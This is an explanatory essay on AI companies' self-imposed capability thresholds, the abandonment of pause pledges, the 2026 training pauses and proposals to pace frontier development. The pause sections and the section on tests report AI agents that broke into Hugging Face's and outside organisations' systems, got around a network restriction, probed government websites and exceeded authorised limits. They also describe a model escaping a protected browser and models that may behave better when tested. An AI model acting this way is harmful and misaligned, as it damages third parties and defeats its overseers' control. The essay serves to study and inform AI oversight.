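While campaigners were asking governments for a fixed ceiling, the leading AI companies set conditional limits for themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, six months after the open letter that called for a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Each company writes its own rules, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so how firm its limits are depends on its willingness to obey them when that becomes expensive.

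### How a conditional limit works

To set such a limit, a company describes a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability would need. It then tests its models during development. If a model has the capability but the safeguards are missing, the company stops until they are in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) borrowed its levels from the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put a chess program at AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) and Anthropic's own models of the time at ASL-2, because those models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to offer much beyond what a search engine could. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean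 something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The definition of ASL-3 includes abilities that a model would gain from further work costing less than 1 per cent of what its training cost. This is sensible for abilities that someone could cheaply restore. Under a similar rule, Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered protein model would have counted as having the ability it lacked, because restoring that ability took less than 0.5 per cent of the original training compute.

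Anthropic distinguished the risks of deploying a model from the risks of possessing one. If a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, a thief who copied its weights could use it even if Anthropic had never released it. A model able to escape could also do harm without being released. The policy therefore required "containment measures", such as stronger security, before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, and Anthropic committed to pause training before a model became too capable for these measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

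The policy specified no highest level, and Anthropic wrote that its goal was not to prohibit more capable models but to make them safe to use. Anthropic also left ASL-4 undefined, promising to define it before training any ASL-3 model. Until then, nobody could hold the company to ASL-4 safeguards, but a list written in 2023 for models several generations away would probably have been wrong.

### When development itself must stop

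OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated models both with and without safeguards, which it called "mitigations". It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

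The framework includes an imaginary case in which a new prompting technique leads OpenAI to forecast that a model will pose a critical cybersecurity risk within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has mitigations that would reduce the risk to high, though it may still do work that makes the model safer. The framework calls pausing a last resort, but a potentially necessary one.

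OpenAI also noted that restricting a model to trusted parties could count as a mitigation, so a model could go from high risk to medium without losing any ability. From the beginning, the ratings that determined whether a model could be released measured risk after safeguards.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British government published. Each company promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below them. This is the clearest promise of the period to stop development, and it covered more companies than any single framework. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

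OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops persuasion and the two lowest ratings from OpenAI's earlier rules, and applies the remaining thresholds to capability rather than to risk after mitigation. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI states in the list of changes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

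| Commitment | When development must stop | What allows it to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Before a model's capability outstrips the containment measures | Containment measures for that level |
| OpenAI, 2023 | When a model reaches critical risk, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, without enough mitigation | Mitigations that bring the risk down to high |
| Seoul, 2024 | When mitigations can't keep the risk below the company's threshold | Mitigations that can |
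| OpenAI, 2025 | When a model reaches Critical capability and OpenAI has not specified safeguards of a Critical standard | Specifying those safeguards, which must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development |

The 2025 version is stricter in one respect. In 2023, a model reached the critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 definition requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, so a less capable model can cross the threshold.

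In other respects it is looser. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient. The leadership can reject an internal advisory group's recommendations, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

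### The inability argument

Until about 2025, companies could satisfy these rules without relying much on safeguards, because their models weren't capable of the worst harms. Researchers call this an inability argument. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Causing the harm would require a certain ability.
2. If the model had that ability, the tests would reveal it.
3. The tests do not reveal it, so the model cannot cause the harm.

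*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that other researchers have written a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. A company with a good inability argument doesn't need to show that its model refuses harmful requests, that its customers are honest or that its filters work. The argument also covers theft, because a harmless model is still harmless after it is stolen.

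But the argument weakens as models improve. A better model may fail the third step, and even an unchanged model may fail it once someone gives it new tools or finds a better way to prompt it. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, so they have to keep renewing the argument. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said its models' "own limitations" had so far made it confident that they were safe to deploy, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems whose limitations would no longer give it that confidence.

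Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 it could no longer make a strong argument that the biology risks from its models were low, because the models passed most of the quick and easy tests. It had already applied its ASL-3 safeguards to some models as a precaution in May 2025.

Once the inability argument no longer holds, a company can restore it by making the model less capable, for instance by filtering the training data, or it can rely on safeguards. The frameworks permit either, but keeping the ability and controlling access to it is usually cheaper, particularly if customers will pay for the ability.

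### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed this pledge. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations.

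Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

It gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The American government had come to prefer competitiveness to safety rules. And a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that higher levels would need. The research organisation RAND says in a report that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

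Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, its staff have a motive to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and can admit that a risk is high without having to pause.

In 2023, Anthropic had rejected part of this reasoning. It wrote in a footnote to its first policy that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". A duty not to cause harm normally works this way, since other people's wrongdoing doesn't excuse one's own. Under the 2026 argument, which is about minimising overall harm, a company may impose a risk if abstaining would leave the world in more danger. This may be correct, but Anthropic has to judge how much safer its presence at the frontier makes the world, and it has an obvious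 interest in the answer.

Critics also complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. The first policy allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second, in 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the old commitments to pause "implied". But the 2023 policy explicitly committed Anthropic to pausing, so the critics have a point, at least about that version.

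Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a stronger warning than a report. They later became more positive, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and they think being open about this is better than maintaining a promise one won't honour. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports, and they note that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. If the problem is one of collective action, they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

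Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy keeps two conditional promises to delay development. Both concern a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic will delay as necessary if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it can't yet match them.

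Anthropic hasn't promised to delay anything in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Yet when teams know each other's capabilities, a close race is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. The promises apply when a company loses least by holding back, which makes them easier to believe but less useful. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions issued between April and July.

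### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had Critical cyber capability under its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it.

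In the same announcement, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. AFP reported that the rollout began two days later.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added software to monitor what the model was doing, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to give defenders wider access later. The published test results show what Astra can do for users with this special access, not for ordinary customers. The threshold therefore led OpenAI to restrict access to the dangerous ability rather than remove it, much as Anderljung and Hazell recommended for the program that designs toxins. There is a good reason to keep the ability, since people who repair software need the same skills as those who attack it.

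How well it works depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence that may stop an attacker whom the model fails to refuse. But refusals alone would not keep out a patient attacker. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the extra safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

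The threshold slowed development. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. This roughly matches the imaginary case from 2023, except that OpenAI did not stop all training of the model.

### The pauses of 2026

The first pause began after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more secure form, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

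For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

Two weeks is a short time. If the compute used for frontier models grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by about 6 per cent in two weeks. Even so, OpenAI said that the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research, and it estimated that monitoring its models took about a fifth as much computing as running them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its chief scientist on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", and a company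 that expects rivals to catch up has a reason to keep its pauses short.

The threshold for Critical capability did not trigger this first halt. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level, and it was not involved in the break-in, so the agents responsible must have been below it. The damage was also far below the framework's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Still, the agents were able to carry out a break-in that nobody had authorised and that OpenAI failed to prevent. Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every training run and test in which models used tools.

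Anthropic's list of dangers had a similar gap. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 removed earlier references to cyber operations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after its models had breached outside organisations during tests. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic paused this work even after dropping its pledge to pause, though the halt was limited and a longer one would be a better test.

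By 25 September, OpenAI had announced another pause, covering all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. The pause had no fixed end, and OpenAI would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got around a restriction on internet access during training five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

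On 28 September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date and far more likely than its predecessor to respect such limits, so evidence of good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't carry over to the next.

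GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved because of its tendencies, which researchers call propensities, rather than its capabilities. A propensity can make a capability more or less dangerous, so a company can reasonably shelve a model because of one. But a rule about propensities does not limit capabilities, since a later model that was more capable and better behaved would pass.

### Can tests find the threshold?

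A conditional limit works only if developers can tell when a model has reached it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they often can't tell in time.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's "time horizon" and expresses it as the time a skilled person would need for the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Two months earlier, it had corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

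If a rule set a threshold at 32 hours and the time horizon doubled every four months, a 20 per cent error would matter little, because it corresponds to less than six weeks of progress. The lack of harder tasks would matter much more, because METR's tests could not distinguish a model at 16 hours from one at 32. Developers could cross the threshold without anyone being able to show it. Writing longer tasks would help, but people also have to do them to provide the comparison, which becomes slow and expensive.

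Anthropic describes a similar "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass the quick tests, but that does not prove they would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Some thresholds can be confirmed only after a model has crossed them. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one sign of Critical ability in self-improvement is that a model has sped up AI progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months. By then, the model would already have helped build its successors. OpenAI calls this sign a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman" AI researcher, which is harder to define.

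Tests can prove an ability more easily than its absence, and Astra's escape from a well-protected browser left little doubt about what it could do. Good behaviour is also hard to prove. In one set of tests, OpenAI tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But even if a model makes no attempt in 100 independent tests, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 similar tasks a day would lead to about 300 attempts. The model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

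A company can partly compensate by acting when it can't rule out a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 and OpenAI did with Astra. As models improve, however, companies will be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities, until nearly every new model counts as possibly over the threshold. The threshold will then no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and safety will depend on whether the safeguards work.

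### The turn to pace limits

A pace limit avoids part of this problem because nobody has to know where the dangerous level is. Suppose models will reach a dangerous level in eight months and the necessary safeguards will take twelve. With perfect tests, a conditional limit would stop development for four months at the threshold. A pace limit could spread the same four-month delay over the whole period, so that models reach the dangerous level when the safeguards are ready. The pace limit still helps if the tests miss the threshold, but it delays everyone even if the threshold turns out to be much further away.

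This idea gained support in the second half of 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

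Embedded evaluators would not slow AI development by themselves, but they could make a later agreement possible, because companies that fear being overtaken need to know whether their rivals are holding back. Coordinating on pace is harder. The companies would have to agree on a measure of progress, and every available measure has the same weaknesses as either compute or tests. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict supply.

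Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, as ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold a model back without an agreement, but it does not address Amodei's worry about what happens when one company holds back and the others don't.

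Donald Trump opposed a slowdown more directly. In mid-September, Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the end of the month, the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Without the American government, an agreement on pace would depend on the companies' promises to each other.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". These measures do not limit AI capabilities or the rate of progress. An auditor could make the companies' own thresholds more credible by checking whether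 a company followed its framework. But if the framework lets the company decide which safeguards are sufficient, the auditor can confirm that the company made that decision but not that it was right.
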